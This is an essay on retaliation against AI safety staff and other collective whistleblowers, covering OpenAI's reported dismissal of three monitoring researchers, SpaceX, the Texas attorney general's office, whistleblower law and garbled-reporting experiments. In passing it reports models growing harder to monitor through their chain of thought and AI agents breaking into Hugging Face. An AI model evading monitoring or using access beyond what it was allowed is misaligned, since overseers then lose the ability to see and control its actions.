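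Two of the three were natural people to ask about an article on hidden reasoning. Many AI models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and researchers read these steps for signs that a model is misbehaving. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on how useful and how fragile this method is, and two of them were its lead authors. At OpenAI, as Korbak and colleagues explain in their joint letter, Korbak investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni worked on commitments between companies to keep such monitoring from getting worse. Wang's job was less closely connected, since she co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

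Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had let researchers from Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine internal records of the break-in. So talking to outsiders about sensitive matters was part of the work, at least for Korbak, METR's technical point of contact.

The three researchers lost their privacy as well as their jobs. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October without naming them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a blog post that cites Gizmodo, the Journal later added their names, citing anonymous sources. The three say they had not told the press about the dismissals.

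### What each side says happened

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only briefly. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on the day of the dismissals, the company announced that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

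OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it means, who received it, or which of the three did what. It hasn't publicly accused them of being The Information's source.

The researchers describe three separate conversations, each with its own reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason given by OpenAI, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time |
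| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared such secrets, and senior people knew of the work and supported it |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she reported the accidental click within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal only verbally and without details, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext and believes the company punished all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

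They also deny leaking to The Information. In their letter they argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, since negotiations between rivals depend on trust and a leak about one participant's designs could easily damage them. It is not conclusive, because someone who feared that the negotiations were failing might have turned to the press.

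Much of the dispute is about whether clear rules existed. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies were "being developed in real time". Both could be partly right. A general ban on sharing confidential information can be clear even if nobody has decided how it applies to an auditor the company has invited in. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. A company could accept that he did this in good faith and still object to what he left in.

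Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt, although Free Press Journal attributes such chats to only some of the researchers. Many people who work on computer security use this setting out of habit. Once the messages are gone, neither side can show whether they contained secrets. An employer that already suspects someone will probably treat the missing messages as a bad sign.

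OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. Describing the information could reveal it, and companies rarely discuss the details of a dismissal in public. But OpenAI could still give the three a written explanation, which Korbak says he never received. Until somebody publishes documents, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed the three for real breaches, on pretexts, or a mixture of both.

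### The joint letter and the reply from Congress

The three addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and published it on 8 October. They recommended that the company keep its promise to give outside auditors access, ensure that its most advanced models can still be monitored, and let safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked it to set out exactly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They wrote that they had heard rumours of allegations about a shared board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised these allegations with them.

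Part of OpenAI's answer came the day before the letter became public, in a memo from a research leader to staff. In the memo, which NPR obtained, the leader strongly agreed with the recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. In response to the letter, OpenAI made a public promise on policy but gave no further detail about the dismissals.

On 29 October Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

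The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the three say they disclosed nothing confidential and spoke to outsiders only as their jobs required. If their account is true, OpenAI dismissed safety staff over ordinary contacts. If OpenAI's account is true, they passed on information they had no right to share, and whether that was justified depends on what they shared.

### Whether the petition played a part

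No public evidence links the dismissals to "Pacing the Frontier". All three researchers had signed it by name in July, but neither they nor OpenAI have said it was a reason. Their letter mentions the petition only because Wang coined the term "pacing". OpenAI had endorsed the petition, two of its most senior scientists had signed it, and there are no reports that any of the other 269 OpenAI employees who signed by name lost their jobs over it.

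All three dismissed researchers were signers, but that does not by itself show that OpenAI used the list to choose them. Named signers made up about 2.6% of OpenAI's staff, so three employees picked at random would all be signers about once in 57,000 times. But these were safety researchers, who were far more likely to sign than sales staff, for example. If 70% of their closest colleagues had signed by name, three people picked from that group would all be signers about a third of the time. The concerns that lead people to sign a petition about AI risk also lead them to work with outside safety groups, so the same people would often do both even if nobody at OpenAI had ever looked at the list.

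The petition could still have mattered without leaving a record, for example if a manager already irritated by outspoken staff became less willing to overlook a mistake. But OpenAI seems unlikely to have learned much from it. The company had hired Korbak and Balesni after their work on monitoring was public, and Wang had used the word "pacing" before a thousand people signed the petition.

### Why investigators start with known critics

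An employer looking for a leaker has reason to begin with people who have objected in public or in a signed complaint, even if most of them are innocent. Suppose 150 people know a secret that appears in the press, and six of them are known critics of the project. The employer thinks a critic is ten times as likely as anyone else to have leaked it. If each critic has a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 1, the six critics total 60 and the other 144 people total 144. The chance that one of the six is the source is then 60 out of 204, or about 29%.

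Each critic has about a 5% chance of being the source, compared with 0.5% for each of the others. Starting with the critics is efficient, because the employer has a 29% chance of finding the source by questioning 4% of the people who know the secret. It is also very likely to be unfair, because in seven cases out of ten the source is somebody else, and six people who leaked nothing have had their phones or homes searched.

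This is roughly what happened to the NSA group. Tamm, who says he called the Times, wasn't on the list of people who had complained to the inspector general. He was a lawyer in another department, and someone looking for critics of the NSA would not have thought of him first.

A joint signature makes it easier to draw up a shortlist of suspects. It is a written record of who objected, and it lasts much longer than a remark in a meeting. The Times story came three years after the Trailblazer complaint, and the searches almost five years after it. A joint signature also shows who knows whom, so suspicion of one signer extends to the others. A list of 272 names narrows the search much less than a list of four. If OpenAI had started with the petition, it would have had to question hundreds of people, including its chief scientist. The position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring would have been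 a better guide, because it dealt with the same subject as the leaked article and far fewer OpenAI employees could have worked on it.

Searching known critics also tends to turn up a breach, even if it is unrelated to the leak. Few people who have handled confidential material for years could hand over every device and document without one coming to light. The FBI was investigating the Times story when it found papers in Drake's home, and those papers became the basis of the case against him. OpenAI was investigating The Information's article, but the reasons it gave for dismissing the three researchers were conversations with METR, conversations with other safety groups, and an email. If the company had searched 150 people as thoroughly, it might have found similar problems with many of them. Even if the breaches were real, the three may have lost their jobs because they were the ones searched.

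### How the two groups differed

The NSA suspects' views were better known than what they had access to. Binney, Wiebe and Loomis had retired in October 2001, when the warrantless programme had barely begun, so by 2005 they could have known only a little of what the Times published. Drake was the only one of the five still at the agency. The OpenAI researchers were all current employees, and Korbak had worked on the problem that The Information wrote about. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason to question them than the FBI had to search the homes of the retired NSA staff, although questioning people does not show that they did anything.

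The consequences also differed. The FBI could search homes with a warrant, and prosecutors could threaten Drake with decades in prison. OpenAI could only ask to see an employee's phone, though an employee who refused might expect to be dismissed for refusing. OpenAI dismissed three employees a few weeks after an article appeared, while the government took more than four years to charge Drake and over a year more to drop the case.

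Acting together did not make the employer hesitate in either case. Losing three people does little harm to a company of OpenAI's size, except in the narrow field where they were experts. OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, when he was on his own. He says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers.

Standing together helped both groups more after the employer had acted than before. Roark's refusal to testify against Drake deprived the prosecutors of a witness who knew the history of the complaint from the inside. At OpenAI, the joint letter let readers compare three stories and see that the company had given three different reasons, which none of the researchers could have shown alone. But OpenAI may also have found it convenient to talk about the three as a unit. It alleges a pattern of misconduct without saying whose,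 so the accusation applies equally to the person who clicked on an email and the person who talked to auditors. The researchers accepted some of this grouping by answering in a joint letter, and if OpenAI ever proved its case against one of them, many readers would stop believing the other two.

Wang says the lesson for people still at OpenAI is that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next". The company denies it. The next open letter could show what its employees believe. If it is about a similar subject and a much larger share of OpenAI's signers withhold their names than in July, the dismissals have probably frightened them.

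## What the law gives to people who act together: SpaceX and the Texas attorney general's office

People dismissed after signing a statement together can sometimes use the law to win compensation. US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, which lawyers call concerted activity. Whistleblower statutes protect anyone who reports wrongdoing to the right authority, whether or not colleagues join in. After SpaceX dismissed eight engineers in 2022 over an open letter, they turned first to labour law, but no court has yet decided whether the company was allowed to dismiss them. Four senior officials whom the Texas attorney general's office dismissed in 2020 relied on a whistleblower statute and won $6.6 million.

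### The letter about Elon Musk

In spring 2022, news outlets reported sexual harassment allegations at SpaceX. In June, a group of employees sent management an open letter about tweets by the company's founder, Elon Musk, some of them sexually explicit. They called the tweets sexual harassment and his public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" (Stephens 2026, *NLRB drops claim SpaceX engineers were fired for Musk-critical open letter*). They wanted SpaceX to distance itself from his posts and reaffirm its harassment policies.

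*SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers' harassment case into arbitration* (Santiago, 2026) reports that SpaceX dismissed four employees the day after the letter circulated, for "conceiving, writing, and distributing" it. Over the following weeks, the personnel department investigated others it suspected of helping. Four more admitted helping and lost their jobs too.

SpaceX targeted the organisers rather than people at random, so more signatures would not have made the organisers safer. The interviews also show that leaving a role unrecorded does little to hide it, because an employee under questioning has to admit it or lie.

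The eight filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in private companies. In January 2024 one of its regional directors issued a complaint accusing SpaceX of illegally interrogating, surveilling and retaliating against workers, as Eidelson and Grush (2024) reported. The NLRB issues a complaint only after its investigation finds merit in the charges. SpaceX maintained that it had dismissed the eight for breaking company policies.

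### What counts as acting together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer that fires someone for doing so breaks the law, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order it to reinstate the person with back pay.

The NLRB set its test for "concerted" activity in the 1980s, in a case about a truck driver named Kenneth Prill. Meyers Industries dismissed him after he complained about his truck's brakes, refused to drive it and reported it to state officials. Another driver had complained about the same truck, but the NLRB ruled against Prill because the two had not acted together. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1987. Under the test, an employee's action is concerted if the employee acts with colleagues, acts on their authority or tries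 to get them to act.

A joint letter passes this test almost automatically. If Prill and the other driver had signed one note about the brakes, he would probably have won. The first co-signer makes a large legal difference, and later ones make hardly any. But when an employer can punish only a few people, each added name gives the signers more practical protection.

Anonymous signers also have the right, since they acted with others. But they have to show that the employer knew or suspected they had signed. A manager who quietly works out who signed and gives another reason for the dismissal is hard to catch.

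### Who is left out

Section 7 does not cover supervisors. Congress excluded them in 1947, shortly after the Supreme Court allowed foremen at the car maker Packard to unionise. It reasoned that employers need the loyalty of the people who manage on their behalf. A supervisor, whatever their job title, is someone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. Since a 1982 decision, the NLRB has generally let companies dismiss supervisors even for joining their own staff's protest.

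This matters for letters by AI staff because the well-known signers who make a letter more persuasive often run teams. Section 7 may not protect a research lead who assigns work and has a real say in hiring, even though it protects a junior engineer who signed the same letter. Senior staff at SpaceX would have faced the same problem.

The act also leaves out independent contractors and government employees, so the dismissed staff of the Environmental Protection Agency are relying on the First Amendment instead.

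### Whether danger to the public counts

Activity for "mutual aid or protection" has to concern the employees' interests as employees, though the connection can be loose. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a paper company in Texas wanted to hand out a union newsletter on company property. It urged them to oppose an anti-union measure in the state constitution and criticised the president for vetoing a minimum wage increase. The Supreme Court held that the law protected them, even though the company's workers already earned more than the minimum, because employees may try to "improve their lot as employees" through politics as well as by bargaining with their employer. It added that activity too loosely connected to their jobs would not be protected.

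The NLRB has had to decide where that point lies in cases about hospitals, nursing homes and buses. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses phoned a state hotline to report that their nursing home was dangerously hot. The NLRB ruled that they had acted for the patients and not for themselves, so the law did not protect them. Yet in 2007 it protected a nurse in Las Vegas who had publicly criticised her hospital's staffing and its effect on patients. Understaffing gives each nurse more work, so her complaint about patient care was also a complaint about her job.

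*Five Star Transportation*, also from 2007, comes closest to a joint letter with a mixed message. As part of one campaign, school bus drivers each wrote to a school committee to oppose giving a contract to a new bus company, which then refused to hire them. The NLRB protected drivers who had written about their pay and conditions, but not those who had raised only general concerns about the children's safety.

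More recently, an NLRB attorney concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired two workers who organised a protest at its headquarters against the war in Gaza. The attorney found that the protest lacked a clear enough tie to their work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. This was internal legal advice, not a ruling by the board, but it is a bad sign for staff who object to how customers use their employer's products.

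Nobody has asked the NLRB to rule on the joint statements by AI staff, so the following table contains only estimates.

| Joint statement | Connection to the signers' own jobs | Likely protection under Section 7 |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" (2024) | Exit contracts, vested pay, retaliation | Good |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026) | Little; concerns military uses of the product | Poor |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | Little; concerns danger to the public | Poor |
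| The dismissed OpenAI researchers' letter (2026) | Their dismissals and the rules for talking to outsiders | Fairly good |

A lawyer for a "Pacing the Frontier" signer could point out that the letter warns about automating AI research, which is the work many signers do. If the Eastex workers could complain about a minimum wage that didn't apply to them, researchers should be able to complain about the automation of their own jobs. But the letter doesn't mention jobs. The signers' worry that capabilities will grow too fast for people to control resembles the bus drivers' concern for the children.

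The organisers of a future letter could improve their legal position by adding a complaint about the work itself, such as Jacob Hilton's 2024 example of a team with too little time to test a model properly. Testers under an impossible deadline are like nurses on an understaffed ward, because the conditions that endanger the public also make their jobs worse. However, some people would refuse to sign a complaint about their employer, probably including executives who share the general concern.

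### When criticism becomes disloyalty

Even a complaint about working conditions can lose protection if employees attack the employer's product. The Supreme Court decided the leading case, usually called *Jefferson Standard*, in 1953. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, printed 5,000 handbills that attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute, and signed them "WBT Technicians". The station dismissed ten of them. The NLRB ordered it to take back one, who had neither sponsored nor handed out the handbills, and the Court let the other nine dismissals stand because those technicians had been disloyal.

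The technicians had signed with a label, much as the anonymous signers of 2024 did. The label didn't hide their identities, because the station had few technicians and knew which of them were in the dispute. Readers also couldn't tell from it that this was a labour dispute. Since then the NLRB has generally protected public criticism if the employees make clear that it relates to a dispute with their employer and it isn't extremely disloyal, reckless or deliberately false.

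Courts disagree with the NLRB about how much disloyalty is too much. Workers at a Jimmy John's franchise in Minneapolis who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees, and the franchise fired six of them. The NLRB ruled for the workers because the posters were about sick leave. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, finding that frightening customers about food safety was too damaging to the business.

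AI staff who say their company's product could kill people are making a much graver claim. "Pacing the Frontier" reduces this risk by naming no company or product, but its vagueness weakens any connection to the signers' working conditions. A signer who adds a comment about their own employer is more exposed, unless the comment is also about how the company treats its staff. Section 7 is also unlikely to protect someone who publishes trade secrets.

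### How SpaceX's case ended without a ruling

The NLRB never decided whether the letter about Musk was protected. The employees had a strong claim under Section 7, because harassment is a working condition and they wrote to their own management. SpaceX stopped the case with two arguments unrelated to the letter.

One of SpaceX's arguments was that the NLRB's structure is unconstitutional. The president can remove the agency's members and in-house judges only for cause, and SpaceX argued that this interferes with the president's power over the executive branch. SpaceX also objected that a single agency makes the rules, investigates and judges. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld orders that froze the case. It found that the limits on removal were probably unconstitutional and that going through the proceedings would itself harm SpaceX. The law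 firm Proskauer noted in February 2026 that two other federal appeals courts had let NLRB cases continue while they considered similar challenges. One of those courts covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. An AI company might still try to bring its challenge in Texas, as SpaceX did.

SpaceX also argued that, as a transport company, it belonged under the Railway Labor Act, which covers railways and airlines. Proskauer describes that act, administered by a different agency, the National Mediation Board, as generally less protective of concerted activity. The NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, rejected the argument, but she lost her post in January 2025. Her acting successor, William Cowen, asked the mediation board for its opinion. The engineers objected that Congress had never given that board authority over space travel, and that SpaceX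 takes only "hand-picked customers" while airlines serve the public. In January 2026 the mediation board sided with SpaceX, reasoning that space transport includes air travel.

The NLRB dismissed the engineers' case on 9 February 2026, more than three and a half years after the letter. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026), the board also signalled that it would stay out of future cases against the company. SpaceX now owns Musk's AI company, xAI, and it is unclear whether xAI's staff also fall outside the NLRB's reach, since writing software has very little in common with running an airline.

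The engineers could not take their Section 7 claim to court themselves, because only the NLRB's general counsel can prosecute such a case. Employees therefore depend on whoever holds that office. Between 2024 and 2026, the officials changed while the law and the facts stayed the same. The same thing happened in the dispute at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, but there the change helped the signers.

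Employees also have a strict limit of six months to file a charge, so the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026 have until about 1 April 2027, assuming none of them counts as a supervisor.

### The engineers' second attempt

All eight engineers also sued SpaceX in California for harassment, gender discrimination and retaliation. They had signed employment contracts that required disputes to go to arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury. SpaceX asked to have the case moved to arbitration.

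A federal law from 2021 lets workers who allege sexual harassment stay in court even if they signed an arbitration agreement. SpaceX argued that alleging harassment was not enough, and that the engineers' claims first had to be detailed enough to survive an early request to dismiss them. The trial judge disagreed, as the National Women's Law Center's *Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX* explains. On 10 November 2026 the appeals court also rejected SpaceX's argument, by two votes to one. It ruled that Congress had used "allege" in its ordinary sense, and that a claim of retaliation for opposing harassment counts as a harassment dispute. The dissenting judge warned that anyone could now escape arbitration by calling a dispute sexual harassment.

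Nearly four and a half years after SpaceX dismissed them, the engineers still have a case because of what their letter was about. If AI staff with similar contracts signed a letter about AI risk, they could not use the 2021 law to keep a dispute over it in court.

### The Texas deputies

In the autumn of 2020, eight senior officials in the Texas attorney general's office reported the attorney general, Ken Paxton, to the FBI. They accused him of abusing his position to help Nate Paul, a property investor and political donor, for example by hiring an outside lawyer to look into Paul's complaints about business rivals. They told Paxton and his office about the report on 1 October, according to Fox 4's *Texas AG Ken Paxton's former aides awarded $6.6m judgement in whistleblower case*. Some of the eight later resigned. Four whom the office had fired, Blake Brickman, David Maxwell, Mark Penley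 and Ryan Vassar, sued in November.

Section 7 would not have protected the whistleblowers in the Texas attorney general's office, because they were senior managers and worked for a state government. Instead, they used the Texas Whistleblower Act, which forbids a public employer to punish an employee for reporting a violation of law in good faith to an appropriate law enforcement authority. The Act doesn't require anyone else to have reported, so Maxwell would have had the same claim if he had gone to the FBI alone.

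The act also helps employees prove the employer's motive. If a dismissal comes within 90 days of a report, the court presumes the report caused it unless the employer shows otherwise. The four reported in the autumn and had sued by mid-November.

In April 2025 Judge Catherine Mauzy found that Paxton's office had broken the law. Bloomberg Law's *Texas AG Hit With $6.67 Million Whistleblower Firings Judgment* (2025) notes that she also found the four former aides had made their report in good faith. The Texas Tribune's *Attorney General Ken Paxton’s former aides win $6.6 million in whistleblower case* (2025) reports that each of them received between $1.1 million and $2.1 million for lost wages, emotional pain, legal fees and other costs. The awards differed because each person had a separate claim.

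The four had waited almost four and a half years for this judgment, about as long as the SpaceX engineers have now waited. In February 2023, Paxton had offered to settle for $3.3 million, half of the eventual judgment, and asked the Legislature to pay. The Texas House responded by investigating the allegations, then impeached him, relying heavily on what the dismissed officials knew. The state Senate acquitted him. He later stopped contesting the facts of the lawsuit but appealed the judgment, and did not drop the appeal until July 2025. Klibanoff (2026), in *Paxton whistleblower endorses Talarico in Texas Senate race*, writes that he never appealed, but The Texas Tribune had reported both the appeal and its withdrawal.

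Even then, the Legislature had to approve the money. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the judgment would accrue $1.2 million in interest if it stayed unpaid until 2027. Taxpayers, not Paxton, pay the judgment, so it does little to deter the official responsible. He has admitted no wrongdoing, his office called the four "rogue employees", and in September 2026 he was running for the US Senate.

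Reporting together did not protect the deputies' jobs, although there were eight of them and they ran much of the office. It probably did help people believe them. Several witnesses with direct knowledge gave the House a stronger case than one could have, and they also testified at the Senate trial. The payout came from rights that each deputy held separately. Those rights can still deter an employer in proportion to the number of people it punishes. Dismissing four reporters leads to four claims, which would cost about $1.65 million each at the average award in this case.

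### Why a public letter falls outside whistleblower law

The Texans went to the FBI. The Texas Whistleblower Act would not have covered an open letter. The laws that AI staff can use, or may soon be able to use, don't cover open letters either.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | Protection for a public letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | Employees | Violations of law | None stated |
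| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the act | None stated |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed federal law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security gaps, violations of federal law, or poor responses to serious dangers | None stated |

California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects reports to government agencies, to managers, to colleagues with the power to investigate, and to public bodies holding an inquiry. SB 53, which California passed in September 2025 for developers of the most powerful AI models, also protects reports about dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident,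 and must involve a listed type of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping control. It is also unclear which employees count as "responsible for" safety risks.

The statute, as FindLaw publishes it, permits disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists, the public, or colleagues in general. Even members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority", according to the Institute for Law & AI.

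The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is wider and would let staff go to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or their own managers. Companies could not make employees waive these rights or go to arbitration first. If the Labor Department had not decided a complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to a federal court with a jury. An agency that lost interest could therefore delay a case but could not end it, whereas the NLRB was able to end the engineers' claim under Section 7.

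But the bill is "entirely silent" on going public, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when reporting would be futile. This resembles the fourth demand of the "Right to Warn" letter, and it would raise the question that letter left open of who decides that a channel has failed. Gitau and colleagues treat a channel as having failed if it takes no adequate action "within a reasonable period", but a company and a worried employee could easily disagree about how long that is.

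They call such protection unprecedented in the US, but federal employees already have something like it. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights. His agency later fired him, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that whistleblower law could protect what he had told the press. He was warning about the safety of passengers, not his own working conditions. No federal statute of that kind would protect an employee of a private AI company who did the same today.

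The bill has not become law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them their best chance of a vote.

### Sending the letter to an official as well

Signers could try to get some legal protection by sending their letter to an authority before publishing it. Suppose five safety researchers write to California's attorney general with evidence that their company has hidden test results, and post the same text online a week later. SB 53 would protect their report to the attorney general. If the company fired them, they would have to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for a legitimate reason.

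The company would reply that it had dismissed them for the publication, which SB 53 doesn't protect. The outcome would depend largely on timing and on what managers had written to one another. The signers would have a stronger case if the company had begun investigating them before the text went online.

The tactic is nearly useless for a general warning. These statutes protect people who disclose information about a danger or a violation, and "Pacing the Frontier" contains mostly opinion. Its signers would have to add specific facts to qualify for protection, and those facts would expose the anonymous signers.

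An organiser who drafts a letter, collects names or checks that anonymous signers are genuine may not personally disclose anything. SpaceX dismissed its engineers for exactly this kind of work. The federal bill protects people who help an official investigation, but not explicitly those who help a colleague make a disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add that protection. Section 7 protects organisers better because it exists to protect efforts to get colleagues to act together.

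The sums at stake may also be too small to deter a rich company. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a company as a large developer. The federal bill would give employees who win their cases twice their lost pay, but it doesn't say whether pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half, doubling it would only replace roughly what the engineer had lost.

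Some AI staff will sue alone under state law whatever Congress does. A former xAI engineer did so in California in June 2026, saying the company fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

People who sign a public letter in California may be better protected by a law unrelated to whistleblowing. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to use the threat of dismissal to influence them. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read "political activities" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to back an international effort, which looks like a political cause. The law's protection doesn't depend on how many people sign, whether they manage others or whether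 the letter mentions working conditions. The law fits "We Will Not Be Divided" less well, because the signers of that letter were asking their own employers to refuse a customer's demands. A company could argue that it was enforcing a business decision, not controlling anyone's politics.

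## Experiments on spreading suspicion and sharing responsibility

The SpaceX engineers and the Texas deputies turned to the law after they had lost their jobs. Economists have studied a way to protect people earlier, by making it hard to tell who reported. The method, called garbling, records some people as reporters at random, so that a recorded report doesn't prove that the person reported. The first test outside a laboratory took place at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Another experiment looked at how each person in a group may leave the reporting to somebody else.

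### How garbling works

Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether a manager has broken a safety rule, and 10 say yes. A computer stores those 10 answers unchanged but switches 18 of the 90 no answers (20%) to yes. The file now lists 28 people as saying yes. Anyone who sees it can infer only that each of them has a 10 in 28 chance, about 36%, of having actually said yes. Without this garbling, the chance would be 100%.

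The company can still work out what share of people complained. If nobody had complained, 20% of the answers in the file would be yes. The actual figure is 28%, and the computer leaves 80% of the noes unchanged, so the true share is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%.

This protection puts the eighteen people whose answers the computer switched under suspicion for something they didn't do. A manager who wanted to punish all ten complainers would have to punish those eighteen as well. The other 72 avoid suspicion because the computer never changes a yes to a no.

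Garbling hides people best when few of them complain. If one of the 100 complains, the file contains about 21 yeses, each with a 5% chance of being real. If 50 complain, it contains about 60, each with an 83% chance. Named signers, by contrast, are usually safer in larger numbers.

In randomised response, an older method, respondents garble their own answers. They roll a die in private, say yes if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say no, and if everybody does that, a yes is no longer deniable. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, predicted that randomised response would be no better than asking directly, but it did better in their laboratory experiments. Garbling by computer, which they call hard garbling, also beat direct questions, though some participants made false accusations.

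### Why an employer who knows who reported can silence everyone

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2018), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, explain the value of garbling with a model of three people: a manager who may be misbehaving, an employee who knows about it, and a superior who wants to stop it. If the superior sends an inspector only when the employee reports something, the manager can threaten to dismiss the employee if an inspector comes. An inspection would prove that the employee had talked, so the employee keeps quiet and no inspector comes. The manager never has to carry out the threat, so it can be as harsh as the manager likes. The superior hears no complaints and may think all is well.

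Now suppose that the superior sends an inspector 60% of the time after a report and 20% of the time without one. Keeping quiet would cut the employee's risk of dismissal only from 60% to 20%, instead of from 100% to zero. To frighten the employee as much as before, the manager would have to threaten something two and a half times as bad. Even when the employee kept quiet, the manager would have to carry out the threat one time in five and lose a useful worker.

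Garbling weakens threats but doesn't rule them out. Boudreau and colleagues warn in their 2024 slides on the Bangladesh experiment that managers may respond with harsher retaliation, and that workers may learn to use the noise as cover for accusing innocent managers. A fall in complaints could therefore mean either better behaviour or more effective threats.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose starting with mild consequences and adding noise until people are willing to complain. The superior can then make the consequences more serious while keeping recorded complaints just as noisy. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, an earlier paper on their theory of multiple accusers, Pei and Strulovici (2019) also suggest lighter punishment, because in their theory heavy punishment makes accusers' reports less informative.

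### The experiment in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues interviewed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a clothing company with more than 25,000 employees. The company's leaders wanted to know how managers treated staff. About four in five of the workers were women, and more than 90% of managers were men. Interviewers called outside working hours and asked whether a line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed the worker in the past year. For each type, they read out a list of actions, and the worker could say yes without saying which had happened.

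The researchers randomly varied three things:

- **Garbling.** Some workers answered direct questions. Others heard that the system would record at least one in five answers as yes, whatever people said.
- **Rapport.** Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust.
- **Identifying details.** Some interviewers didn't ask for the worker's team or supervisor.

The table compares garbling with direct questions. The last column applies the formula from the example above to the rates the researchers estimated from all the garbled interviews.

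| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase | Chance that a recorded yes was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% | 44% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% | 23% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% | 29% |

The relative increases look enormous partly because so few people answered yes to a direct question. The comparison group had about 400 workers, so 1.5% and 1.8% are six or seven people. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, but they are also uncertain. The researchers' 2024 slides use the method they had originally planned for calculating margins of error, and by that method the increase for sexual harassment could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 9 points. The 2023 paper reports narrower margins, which it justifies by the fact that the computer switched a fixed number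 of answers in each batch. All three increases are statistically significant with either method.

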